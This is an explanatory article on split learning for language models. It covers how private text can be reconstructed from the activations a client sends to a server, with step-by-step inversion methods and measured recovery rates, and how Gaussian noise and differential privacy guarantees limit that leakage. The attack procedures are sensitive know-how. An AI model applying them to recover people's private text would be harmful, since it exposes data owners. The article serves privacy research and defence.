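# Gaussian noise and compression as privacy defences for the activations exchanged in split learning of language models

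## What does split learning send to the server, and how much text can be read from it?

Split learning trains or runs a neural network across two machines so that the owner of private data does not have to hand it over. The client holds the data and runs the first few layers, and the server runs the rest, which is usually most of the network. The server receives only the numbers that the client's layers compute from the data. The method has spread to large language models because fine-tuning one (training it further on one's own text) takes more hardware than most owners of private text have, and because the companies that own the models often prefer not to give them out.

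The activations sent to the server reveal most of the text, so researchers have tried altering them before they leave the client. One approach adds Gaussian noise, which consists of random values drawn from a bell curve. Another is compression, in which the client sends fewer numbers than its layers produced. The value of either defence depends on how much an attacker could read without it and how it affects the model.

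### Where the model is cut

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and privacy researchers still use it because it is small. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, and the vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position using the vectors before it. The model then uses the final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

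An activation is the vector a layer computes for one token. In GPT-2, a 32-token passage gives 32 activations at each layer, or 24,576 numbers. The cut is the layer boundary where the client's part of the model ends and the server's begins. If the client keeps the first six layers, it sends the sixth layer's activations to the server.

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements. With one cut, the client sends the server its activations and the labels, which are the correct answers that training compares with the model's predictions. The server finishes the computation, calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and sends back the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations. The client needs the gradient to update its own layers.

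When a language model is split this way, sending the labels to the server reveals the client's text, because the label at each position is the next token. The two-cut, or U-shaped, arrangement avoids this by keeping the last layers, the labels and the loss computation on the client. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, give an example with LLaMA2-chat-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The client holds the embeddings, the first two layers and the last two, and the server holds the 28 in between. This arrangement doubles the traffic, since activations and gradients cross the network at both ends of the server's part.

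| | One cut | Two cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Training, client to server | activations, plus labels if the server computes the loss | activations from the first layers, then gradients for the server's output |
| Training, server to client | gradients for the client's activations | the server's output activations, then gradients for the client's first activations |
| Inference, client to server | one activation per token | one activation per token |
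| Inference, server to client | the predicted next token | the server's output activations |

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer prompts, involves no labels or gradients, but the server still receives activations. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) counts them for the two-cut case. The server receives activations for the whole prompt on the first pass, then one more for each token the model writes except the last. After a prompt of *n* tokens and a reply of *m* tokens, it has collected *n* + *m* − 1 activations at each cut.

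The server can also infer labels that the client does not share. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a server that feeds the activations into its own copy of the model, infers the labels from them, and so recovers the input.

### The attacker and the public copy

Nearly all of this research assumes a passive attacker, who records the traffic and changes nothing. The most detailed measurements on GPT-2 come from one research programme, that of Georgios Politis and Evangelos Pappas at Setloop.io. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) places the attacker at a single cut. The attacker could be an eavesdropper on the line, or an operator who sees only the vectors that arrive. They have a handful of public documents and a copy of the client's layers, but never get the private text, the labels or the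 server's layers.

An attacker with a copy of the client's layers can test a guess by running the guessed text through them and checking whether the same activations come out. A public copy consists of the pretrained weights that the model's developer released, which anyone can download. A trained copy consists of the client's own layers after fine-tuning, which the attacker could get only through a leak. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, go further and assume that the server knows the entire model, including the client's layers.

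A public copy of the client's layers usually remains useful to an attacker after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the released weights only slightly and the client's activations must still work with server layers that started from the same release. Chen and colleagues call this the "Not-too-far" property and tested it by deliberately moving the client's layers further from the public weights. Before the joint training began, the client tuned its own layers of LLaMA2-chat-7B on code instructions for up to 24,000 steps. The changes were stored in small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters), whose overall magnitude grew from 19.59 to 32.89. They scored the attack with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence that the reconstruction and the original share in the same order, with 100 for a perfect match. An attack built on the public weights scored 80.50 before this extra tuning and 82.63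 after it. The same attack scored 82.27 on Vicuna, a chat model that others had made by fine-tuning LLaMA2.

Public weights are less useful to an attacker at deeper cuts. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked activations from the sixteenth of 32 layers in Llama-3-8B and in a medical model fine-tuned from it. On mental-health prompts, an attacker with the exact weights reached an F1 score of 90.63. (F1 combines the share of reconstructed tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered.) With the public Llama-3 weights against the medical model, the same method reached 32.12. Training the public weights to imitate the medical model's activations raised the score to 43.35. Small differences in weights carry through sixteen layers, all of which the optimisation has to invert. The public copy works well for the attacker at the shallow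 cuts that a client with little computing power can run, but this may not hold for deeper cuts or more heavily fine-tuned models.

### Measuring what leaks and what a defence costs

Token recovery is the share of private tokens that the attacker reconstructs correctly. Whole-document recovery is much stricter and counts only documents in which every token is correct. Neither is informative without a guessing baseline, the score of an attacker who ignores the activations and always guesses the most common token. This attacker recovers two or three per cent of tokens in ordinary English prose and much more in repetitive text. Leakage is the amount by which an attack's score exceeds the baseline.

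On the other side of the ledger stands the quality of the model, which a defence will tend to damage. The usual measure is cross-entropy on held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on. At each position one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithm:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

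Cross-entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that gives it a probability of one hundredth has a loss of 4.6 nats. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy, and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The undefended GPT-2 models of Politis and Pappas had a held-out perplexity of 36.05, or a cross-entropy of 3.58 nats. A defence that adds 0.1 nats to the cross-entropy raises the perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever its starting value.

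### Reading text from activations, step by step

The main attack of Politis and Pappas needs nothing but activations, the public copy and 32 public passages of 32 tokens each.

The attacker begins by running the public passages through the copy of the client's layers. This gives 1,024 pairs, each made of an activation *h* and the embedding *e* of the token at that position. From these pairs the attacker fits a linear map *W* by ridge regression, that is, by choosing the *W* that minimises

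$$\sum_i \lVert W h_i - e_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large entries, which is necessary here because each output of the map has 768 coefficients to fit from only 1,024 examples. A map this simple probably works partly because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so the original embedding is still part of the sum after six layers.

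Next the attacker applies *W* to each private activation to estimate the token's embedding. The estimate is seldom exact, so the attacker compares it with every embedding in the vocabulary and lists the 32 tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it.

In the last step, the attacker chooses among the 32 candidates, building the text from left to right using beam search with a width of two. At each position, the attacker extends the two best partial texts with each of the 32 candidates, runs the resulting 64 texts through the copy of the client's layers, and keeps the two whose activations are closest to those the client actually sent. For a 32-token passage, this takes about 2,000 checks, compared with some 1.6 million if the attacker tried the whole vocabulary at every position.

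The beam search can fail if the right token is missing from the list of 32, or if a wrong token produces a closer match because the public copy differs slightly from the model the client is running.

### Exact search and trained inverters

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents SipIt, an algorithm that recovers text without a fixed list of candidates. An activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so an attacker who knows the first *t* − 1 tokens can find token *t* by trying vocabulary items until one reproduces the observed activation within a small tolerance. The attacker then repeats the search at the next position. The number of tries is at most the vocabulary size times the length of the text, and a gradient that points towards likely candidates usually shortens the search considerably.

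SipIt relies on each activation matching only one prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this is almost always so. For two different prompts, they consider the squared distance between the final activations as a function of the model's weights. Given the smooth components of an ordinary transformer, this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same activation.

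The theorem guarantees that two activations differ, but it sets no lower limit on how much. This matters for privacy because noise and compression can hide small differences. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantisation, which rounds numbers to fewer bits, as a way to produce collisions deliberately.

A trained inverter takes the opposite approach to SipIt and does its work in advance. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the attacker passes a large body of public text through the public copy of the client's layers and trains a small recurrent network to turn the resulting activations back into tokens. Reading a private text then takes a single pass, with no search and no checking. The weakness is that the inverter learns the kind of text it was trained on. Against LLaMA2 cut after its sixth layer, an inverter trained on code recovered private code with a ROUGE-L of 95.78, and one trained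 on Wikipedia text managed 55.18 on the same code. (Their full attack goes on to refine the inverter's guess, using the gradients as well.)

ActInv, an attack by Fan and Wang, treats all the embeddings of a prompt as free variables and adjusts them together over 2,000 steps until the client's layers turn them into the observed activations. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. On long prompts, it is several times faster than SipIt, which rebuilds the text one position at a time.

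### What comes back from an undefended GPT-2

For their main experiment, Politis and Pappas fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They attacked each model twice on the same 256 held-out passages of 32 tokens, once with the cut after the third layer and once after the sixth. In a companion paper, *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) ran a trained inverter on the same models and passages. The table gives percentages for three attackers who see only activations.

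| Cut after layer | Attacker's copy | Linear map and beam search, tokens | Linear map and beam search, whole documents | SipIt (128 steps per token), tokens | Trained inverter, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | public | 97.39 | 43.13 | 97.45 | 91.90 |
| 3 | trained | 97.81 | 51.41 | 98.89 | 91.90 |
| 6 | public | 94.20 | 13.71 | 95.25 | 91.67 |
| 6 | trained | 94.81 | 20.23 | 98.14 | 91.67 |

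When the model is cut after layer six, an attacker with the public copy recovers 94.20% of tokens and reconstructs 13.71% of passages without error. Inference sends the same activations as training, so these figures also apply to an attacker who observes the model only after training. An attacker who also reads the gradients during training recovers more.

Token accuracy was 94% but whole-document recovery only 14%, mostly because recovering a document requires getting all 32 tokens right. If each token were correct with probability 0.942, independently of the others, all 32 would be correct 14.8% of the time. Errors were more common at the first token, however, which was wrong in 2,408 of 5,120 reconstructions, limiting whole-document recovery to about 53%. In roughly a third of those cases, the wrong token differed from the right one only by a leading space, which a reader would not notice.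 Whole-document recovery is therefore a strict test, and a low score on it is weak evidence of privacy.

The tokens an attacker misses tend to be those that a reader could fill in. Across all their activation and gradient attacks on undefended models, Politis and Pappas recovered at least 97.64% of the numbers in the passages and between 67.36% and 97.44% of the names, which they had marked with AI assistance before running the attacks. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, found that common function words caused most of the failures of a different method on GPT-2's last layer, because the embeddings of such words lie close together and the search confuses neighbours. The method recovered content words almost perfectly.

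The trained copy helps SipIt most, by 2.9 points at layer six, as expected for a method that looks for an exact match. It helps the linear map and beam search by only 0.6 points, probably because most of the remaining errors occur where the correct token was not in the list of 32. The clients in this experiment trained on just 128 short passages, so the small gap between the two copies has been shown only for light fine-tuning.

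Politis and Pappas wrote their own version of SipIt, which can make errors because it accepts its best candidate when it reaches its step limit. The original program, given GPT-2's exact weights, makes no such errors on short texts. Słowikowski and Majewski ran it on the last-layer activations of 100 ten-token prompts, and it recovered every prompt completely, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method is slower, but it lets an attacker with exact weights and clean activations check whether a reconstruction is correct without seeing the original text. When the attacker feeds the finished guess back through the model, the mismatch with the observed activations is about ten orders of magnitude smaller for a correct prompt than for an incorrect one.

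### How the kind of text changes the result

The companion paper varied the text but kept the same model, public copy and cut after layer six. This time Politis and Pappas used a weaker attacker, who applies the linear map and picks the nearest token, without beam search. Each row pools 3,072 token positions from three runs.

| Text | Guessing baseline (%) | Token recovery (%) | Excess (points) |
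|---|---|---|---|
| Python source code | 20.31 | 64.94 | 44.63 |
| Templated clinical notes | 6.25 | 100.00 | 93.75 |
| Wikipedia (WikiText-2) | 2.64 | 63.25 | 60.61 |

Recovery rates for code and Wikipedia are about the same, but code repeats its most common token so often that guessing that token every time is right a fifth of the time. The activations therefore add 16 points less to what an attacker could guess for code than they do for Wikipedia. (These gains are simple differences. Politis and Pappas print slightly larger values for code and Wikipedia because they start from the upper confidence limit of the recovery.) The perfect score on the clinical notes does not carry over to real patient records, because Politis and Pappas generated the notes from templates, which made the text highly regular.

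The Wikipedia row also gives a rough idea of how much the beam search helps. The linear map alone recovered 63% of tokens, while the attacker who also checked candidates through the client's layers recovered 94%. The two experiments used different text samples, so the comparison is approximate.

The same simple attacker recovered a larger share of the text from longer passages of inference traffic. Recovery rose from 82.50% at 64 tokens to 90.22% at 128 for Wikipedia text, and from 79.70% to 86.71% for code. An experiment on 32-token passages therefore does not overstate what this attacker could recover from a full page. One possible cause of the increase is that longer public passages also give the attacker more pairs for fitting the map.

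### Deeper cuts and larger models

A client could try to protect itself by keeping more layers. On GPT-2, moving the cut from layer three to layer six lowered token recovery by three points for the attacker with the public copy, and reduced the number of documents recovered in full by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency on several models with their trained inverter, which scored above 90 at shallow cuts and lower at deeper ones.

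Dong and colleagues tested how much text could be recovered at each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, using 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens and an attacker who had the exact model weights. At layer 2, optimising the embeddings directly recovered 52.61% of prompts exactly, with an F1 of 88.22. This method failed at deeper layers because its gradients became enormous, and on a sample of prompts at layer 16 it reached an F1 of only 7.56. They then restricted the search by writing each unknown embedding as a weighted sum of about 4,000 basis vectors, so that the optimiser adjusted the coefficients and could keep them within bounds. This raised the F1 at layer 16 to 69.13, with 31.73% of prompts recovered exactly. At the last layer the F1 was still 55.97, though only 3.97% of prompts were recovered exactly.

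Much of the apparent protection from depth was therefore due to a fault in the optimiser, though depth still makes more work for the attacker. Consistent with this, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered the complete text from the last layer of GPT-2 with exact weights. Depth may protect more when a defence is already in place. When Fan and Wang set half of the numbers in each activation of Qwen3-0.6B to zero, the share of correct tokens in their reconstructions fell from 99.76% with two layers on the client to 77.74% with seven.

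Using a larger model than GPT-2 does not appear to protect the text. Fan and Wang attacked undefended models from the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 30 billion parameters) and the Falcon family (1 to 10 billion), with the first five layers on the client. The inputs were general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical consultations averaging 112. They measured precision (the share of reconstructed tokens that are right) and recall (the share of original tokens recovered). On the general questions, precision and recall were 99.91% and 99.31% for Qwen3-8B, and 99.95% and 99.49% for the 30-billion-parameter model. Among the Falcon models, the smallest leaked least, with a precision of 95.69% at 1 billion parameters against 99.25% at 10 billion. The attackers had the client's exact layers, so these figures correspond to those for the trained copy in the GPT-2 experiments.

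Fan and Wang also compared attacks on Qwen3-8B, scoring each by the average of precision and recall. Their own attack, ActInv, scored 99.52, and the restricted search of Dong and colleagues scored 88.32. A trained inverter scored only 43.08, far below what Chen and colleagues report for theirs, so trained inverters vary widely in strength. SipIt was too slow for full prompts, so they compared it with ActInv on prompts cut to a tenth of their length. Both scored about 99.7, but SipIt took 4.92 minutes per prompt and ActInv took 0.78.

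Length has not been much of an obstacle to reconstructing prompts from models of this size. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.88. They recovered none of their long Llama-3 prompts without error, which is unsurprising over thousands of tokens. But with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, also at the middle layer, they recovered 64% of the long prompts in one set of coding problems exactly. They suspect that extra bias terms in Qwen's attention layers make its activations easier to invert, though they did not test this. On mental-health prompts, the F1 was 88.34 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 78.53 for the 8-billion-parameter model under the same settings. Attacking the larger model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory, which a company running a 70-billion-parameter server could easily provide.

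## How does Gaussian noise protect an activation, and what does its privacy guarantee promise?

A client can weaken these attacks by adding random numbers to every activation before sending it. The idea predates split language models. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. At a noise scale of 0.5, the attacker's reconstructions kept the broad shape of each digit, and at 1.0 they were illegible. These results cover only the attack tested. Differential privacy gives a bound that holds whatever the attacker's method or computing power, and it is now the usual way to decide how much noise to add.

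### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Let *M* be the whole procedure that turns a private input into the numbers sent, noise included. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ that the guarantee covers and any set *O* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O] + \delta$$

Under this guarantee, the server would have been nearly as likely to receive the same numbers if the text had been different. When δ is zero, nothing the server receives can multiply the odds between two candidate texts by more than *e* to the power ε. An attacker who starts out thinking the two equally likely can become at most 73% sure of one of them if ε is 1, but up to 99.97% sure if ε is 8. δ allows for rare outputs on which the bound fails, and researchers often set it to 0.00001.

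*DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes central from local differential privacy. In the central setting, a trusted party collects everyone's raw data and adds noise to the results it releases. Split learning has no such party because the client does not trust the server. The client therefore needs local differential privacy, in which each person adds noise before anything leaves their machine, and the inequality holds for any two inputs that person might have had.

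The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the largest distance between the vectors that two covered inputs can produce. Attention layers put no fixed limit on that distance, so the client imposes one by clipping each activation *h* to a maximum length *C*:

$$\operatorname{clip}(h) = h\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert h\rVert}\right)$$

At worst, two clipped vectors point in opposite directions, so Δ = 2*C*.

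### How much noise the guarantee requires

The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to each number in the clipped activation. The textbook choice is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

If *C* = 1, then Δ = 2. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the square root is 4.84 and σ is about 9.7. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so the noise vector has a typical length of 9.7 × √768, or about 270, while the clipped activation has a length of at most 1.

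The proof of the textbook formula covers only ε below 1, so the example sits at its very edge. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the formula adds more noise than necessary in its valid range and cannot be extended to large ε. They replaced it with an exact condition, which depends only on ε, δ and the ratio of sensitivity to noise, *r* = Δ/σ. The guarantee holds at exactly those noise levels for which

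$$\Phi(r/2-\varepsilon/r) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-r/2-\varepsilon/r) \le \delta$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below *t*. The left side shrinks as σ grows, so a simple numerical search finds the smallest σ that satisfies it. This is the analytic Gaussian mechanism. The table applies both rules to the example, still with *C* = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Textbook σ | Exact σ | Length of the exact noise, relative to the activation |
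|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 9.69 | 7.46 | 207 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 33 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 28 |
| 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.24 | 0.35 | 9.7 |

At ε = 1, the exact rule needs 41% less noise variance than the textbook rule. By ε = 10, the textbook σ is too small, and its true δ is about 0.000023, more than twice the target. In the last row, noise with σ = 0.35*C* satisfies the definition only at an ε of about 40. That allows the odds to change by a factor of about 10¹⁷, which is too loose a bound to restrain an attacker.

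Further computation on a noisy activation does not weaken its privacy guarantee, a property called post-processing. The server may therefore try to remove the noise, and Balle and Wang recommend this because the server knows the noise distribution exactly. For a signal with variance *w*² in each coordinate, the best linear correction multiplies each received value by *w*²/(*w*² + σ²). In the example at ε = 1, that factor is about 1/43,000, so the server's best estimate of the activation is almost zero.

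Subtracting the noise afterwards would be better, but the server's layers are nonlinear, so the client cannot work out how they change its noise. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the model inside the provider's machine. A protected area of the processor, which the provider cannot inspect, handles the nonlinear steps and sends only matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU. Since *W*(*x* + *n*) − *Wn* = *Wx*, the protected area can remove the noise exactly, apart from rounding errors that grow with the noise. This preserves the quality of the replies but requires trusted hardware at the server, which ordinary split learning does not.

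### Telling two tokens apart

Noise 207 times as long as the signal is far more than needed against some attackers. An attacker might rebuild the text one token at a time, as SipIt does, and have every earlier token right. Since noise rules out an exact match, this attacker picks the token whose clean activation is closest to the noisy activation the client sent.

Suppose the true token gives activation *a*, a rival gives *b*, and the client sends *y* = *a* + *n*. Write *D* for the distance between *a* and *b*. Then

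$$\lVert y-b\rVert^2 - \lVert y-a\rVert^2 = D^2 - 2\,n\cdot(b-a)$$

The attacker chooses wrongly when the right side is negative, which happens when the noise, measured along the line from *a* to *b*, exceeds *D*/2. Noise in the other 767 directions changes both distances equally and drops out. Along any single line the noise is an ordinary Gaussian value with standard deviation σ, so

$$\Pr[\text{error}] = Q\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

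where *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value exceeds *t*. The width of the activation does not appear. In the ε = 1 example the noise is hundreds of times longer than the activation, but along the line that matters its scale is only about five times the distance between two perpendicular activations of length 1.

The attacker recovers the right token only if none of the roughly 50,000 rivals in the vocabulary is closer to the noisy activation. By the union bound, the chance that at least one rival is closer is at most the sum of the individual chances. If every rival is 1.41*C* from the true activation, the distance between perpendicular vectors of length *C*, the sum is 50,000 × *Q*(0.71*C*/σ).

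| σ | Chance that one given rival is closer | Sum over 50,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14*C* | 0.00002% | 0.011 |
| 0.35*C* | 2.2% | 1,084 |
| 1.00*C* | 24% | about 12,000 |
| 7.46*C* | 46% | about 23,000 |

At σ = 0.14*C* the noise vector is nearly four times as long as the activation, yet the attacker still recovers the token at least 98.9% of the time. At σ = 0.35*C* the sum exceeds 1 and no longer bounds a probability, but it is still the expected number of wrong tokens that lie closer than the right one. If the candidates lay in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in 768 dimensions, the right token would be closest about 9% of the time at σ = 0.35*C* and about 0.1% of the time at σ = *C*. Both noise levels are far below the 7.46*C* required for ε = 1. Exact recovery can therefore collapse at an ε of 10 or 40, where the formal guarantee is nearly useless.

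The calculation overstates the protection when the attacker has fewer candidates. Suppose the attacker only needs to determine whether a test result was "positive" or "negative". With the same distance between these two candidates, the attacker is right 98% of the time at σ = 0.35*C*, 76% at σ = *C* and 54% at σ = 7.46*C*. Only the last of these noise levels would protect a patient. A language model can also reduce the number of candidates by ruling out words that do not fit the sentence. Differential privacy requires so much noise because its guarantee covers an attacker who has narrowed the candidates to two.

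Real activations are not evenly spaced. Two forms of a word that differ only in a leading space may have activations much closer together than 1.41*C*, which makes them easy to confuse, while an unusual token's activation may be far from all the others. The general bound sums *Q*(*D*/2σ) over the actual distances *D*, so it varies from token to token.

### What the guarantee covers, and how the budget adds up

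A value of ε means little unless we know which inputs are being compared. The unit of protection may be one token, so the bound holds between two texts that differ at a single position. It may also be a whole sequence, so the bound holds between any two texts. Hiding a whole sequence is much harder than hiding one token. In central differential privacy, the unit is usually one record, such as one person's training example.

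Clipping each activation to *C* and adding noise calibrated to a sensitivity of Δ = 2*C* protects a single activation. This is weaker than protecting a token if the client runs any attention layers, because each GPT-2 activation then depends on every earlier token. Changing the first word of a passage therefore changes all the activations after it. An attacker can combine these activations, so a guarantee for the token has to account for all of them.

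The simplest rule for combining releases is that *k* releases, each (ε, δ)-private, are together (*k*ε, *k*δ)-private, but Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the definition in which a single number, μ = 2*C*/σ, measures the leak. Distinguishing two inputs from the output is never easier than telling from one draw whether a Gaussian is centred on 0 or μ. Because *k* independent releases form one longer Gaussian vector, whose two possible centres are at most √*k* times as far apart, μ grows only as √*k*.

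With σ = 7.46 and *C* = 1, one activation has ε = 1. For a 32-token passage, ε is about 7, compared with 32 by simple addition. It rises to about 14 after three training passes over the passage, and a 1,000-token conversation has an ε of about 71. To keep the passage's ε at 1 over all three passes, the client would have to raise σ to about 73. These are worst-case figures because they assume that changing one token can completely reverse the direction of every later activation.

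An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated copies of the same activation. If the client sends an activation seven times with fresh noise at σ = 0.35*C*, the average has noise of 0.13*C*, and the recovery rate in the earlier example rises from about 9% to more than 99%. During fine-tuning, the client's layers change slightly between passes, which makes averaging less effective. A client that keeps its layers frozen can avoid the problem by adding noise once and reusing the same noisy activations in every pass.

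The guarantee that Du and colleagues give by default covers the training text but not the labels. This may be harmless when the label is a film rating, but in language modelling the labels reveal the text, so such a guarantee does not protect the text unless the client uses the two-cut arrangement that Liu and colleagues describe.

### Distance-based privacy

Some defences for text use a different definition, called metric privacy, in which the bound loosens as two inputs get further apart. In Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Split-and-Denoise*, the client runs only the embedding layer and adds noise whose density falls off as *e* to the power −η times its length. For any two token embeddings *x* and *x*′ and any output *y*, this ensures that

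$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]} \le e^{\eta\,\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

The equivalent of ε is η multiplied by the distance between two tokens' embeddings, so it varies from pair to pair. With η = 100, two near-synonyms whose embeddings lie 0.05 apart have an effective ε of 5, and two unrelated words 1.4 apart have an effective ε of 140. If the client multiplies every embedding by ten and divides η by ten, the reported budget is ten times smaller but the privacy is unchanged. A metric budget η therefore can't be compared directly with an ordinary ε, or with the η of a model whose embeddings have a different scale.

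Mai and colleagues report useful results at η of 0.01 and below. At a width of 768, noise with η = 0.01 has an average length of 76,800, while GPT-2 embeddings are a few units long. Their client also runs a small denoising model that takes the noise and the noisy embeddings as inputs, and subtracting the first from the second gives the clean embeddings. At these values of η, much of the remaining quality probably comes from the client's own model, with little help from the server.

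### DP-Forward

DP-Forward is the most developed attempt to apply ordinary local differential privacy to a language model's activations. Du and colleagues applied it to BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole passage at once and is used mainly for classification. Each user runs the first part of the model, *f*, on a text *X* of *n* tokens, which gives an *n* × *d* matrix with one row per token. The user rescales the entire matrix to length *C*, adds a noise matrix *Z*, and sends the result to the provider, who trains the remaining layers on it.

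The sensitivity is 2*C* for any two texts, however long, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. But in a longer text, the average token's row is smaller relative to the noise. When 128 tokens share a total norm of *C*, the average row has a norm of about 0.09*C*, and every number in it still receives noise scaled to 2*C*.

The noise comes from a matrix Gaussian distribution, which can put more noise in some rows or columns than in others. One draws a matrix *Z*′ of independent standard Gaussian values and sets *Z* = *UZ*′*V*ᵀ, where *U* controls the rows and *V* the columns. An earlier method of this kind, the matrix-variate Gaussian mechanism, relied on a loose condition under which the noise grew with the size of the matrix. Du and colleagues extended the exact condition of Balle and Wang to matrices and proved that *Z* gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

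$$\sigma_{\min}(U)\,\sigma_{\min}(V) \ge \frac{\Delta}{B(\varepsilon,\delta)}$$

Here σ_min is a matrix's smallest singular value, the least amount by which it stretches any direction, and *B* is the largest ratio of sensitivity to noise that the exact condition allows. The guarantee depends only on the direction with the least noise, so adding more noise in other directions doesn't strengthen it. In their experiments, Du and colleagues gave every direction the least noise the rule permits, which reduces the mechanism to the analytic Gaussian mechanism, with independent noise of the same scale on every number. Their accuracy figures therefore come from this simpler mechanism, although the matrix version allows the noise to vary by direction.

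The experiments covered three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2 and in IMDb, and judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing (QQP). Texts had up to 128 tokens, training ran for three passes over the data, and *C* was 1. With noise on the model's final output and a local ε of 1, accuracy was 60% on SST-2, 57% on IMDb and 63% on QQP. At ε = 8 it was 87%, 81% and 87%, compared with 92%, 84% and 90% without noise. The older matrix mechanism did no better than chance at any ε up to 8.

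Where the noise is added makes a large difference. Du and colleagues compared positions in a setting where a shuffler mixes the messages of many users before the provider receives them. Shuffling hides who sent what, so the same noise gives a much smaller ε, which is now a central guarantee. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a central ε of about 8. For comparison, it includes DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which adds noise to the gradients instead.

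| Noise added after | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 62.8 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Layer 1 | 80.7 | 50.2 | 79.1 |
| Layer 5 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 88.1 |
| Layer 11 | 89.9 | 82.7 | 90.1 |
| Final output | 90.6 | 82.7 | 90.4 |
| Gradients (DP-SGD) | 87.6 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Nowhere | 91.8 | 83.8 | 90.2 |

Noise added late in the model reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because it passes through fewer layers and partly because the final output is a single vector for the whole text. But a client that sends only the final output has run all of BERT itself. A split-learning client that runs one or two layers is near the top of the table, where IMDb accuracy is at chance. The central figures do not apply to split learning either, because the server usually knows which client sent an activation, and shuffling would not stop it from trying to invert each one it receives. With noise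 on the final output, SST-2 accuracy was higher at a central ε of 1 (88.7%) than at a local ε of 8 (87.4%), which suggests that the central figures used less noise than their ε implies.

Du and colleagues also tested three attacks, all at a central ε of about 8:

- Token inversion from the embedding layer, either by choosing the nearest vocabulary entry or by gradient-based search, recovered every token from clean embeddings. With noise it recovered between 12% and 25%. DP-SGD did almost nothing here, because it leaves the activations themselves clean.
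- A classifier trained to guess a film's genre from the model's output had a success rate of 69% without protection and 54% under DP-SGD. With DP-Forward it fell to 28%, because the classifier answered "action" for nearly every review.
- Attacks that guess whether a text was in the training set succeeded about 65% of the time on the unprotected model. With noise after the first layer or later, they were close to the 50% of a coin toss.

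Only the inversion result matters for split learning, and it comes from the embedding layer, where accuracy was worst. On SST-2, the version of the defence that cut nearest-neighbour recovery to 18% also cut accuracy from 92% to 63%. The good accuracy figures come from other versions of the system.

An appendix covers clients who run only the embedding layer and want protection for single tokens. The appendix's method rescales each row to length *C* and takes *C* as the sensitivity. But two vectors of length *C* are more than *C* apart when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees, and they can be up to 2*C* apart. If the true sensitivity is 2*C*, noise calibrated for ε = 8 gives an actual ε of about 19. The token-level results therefore need a larger ε than reported.

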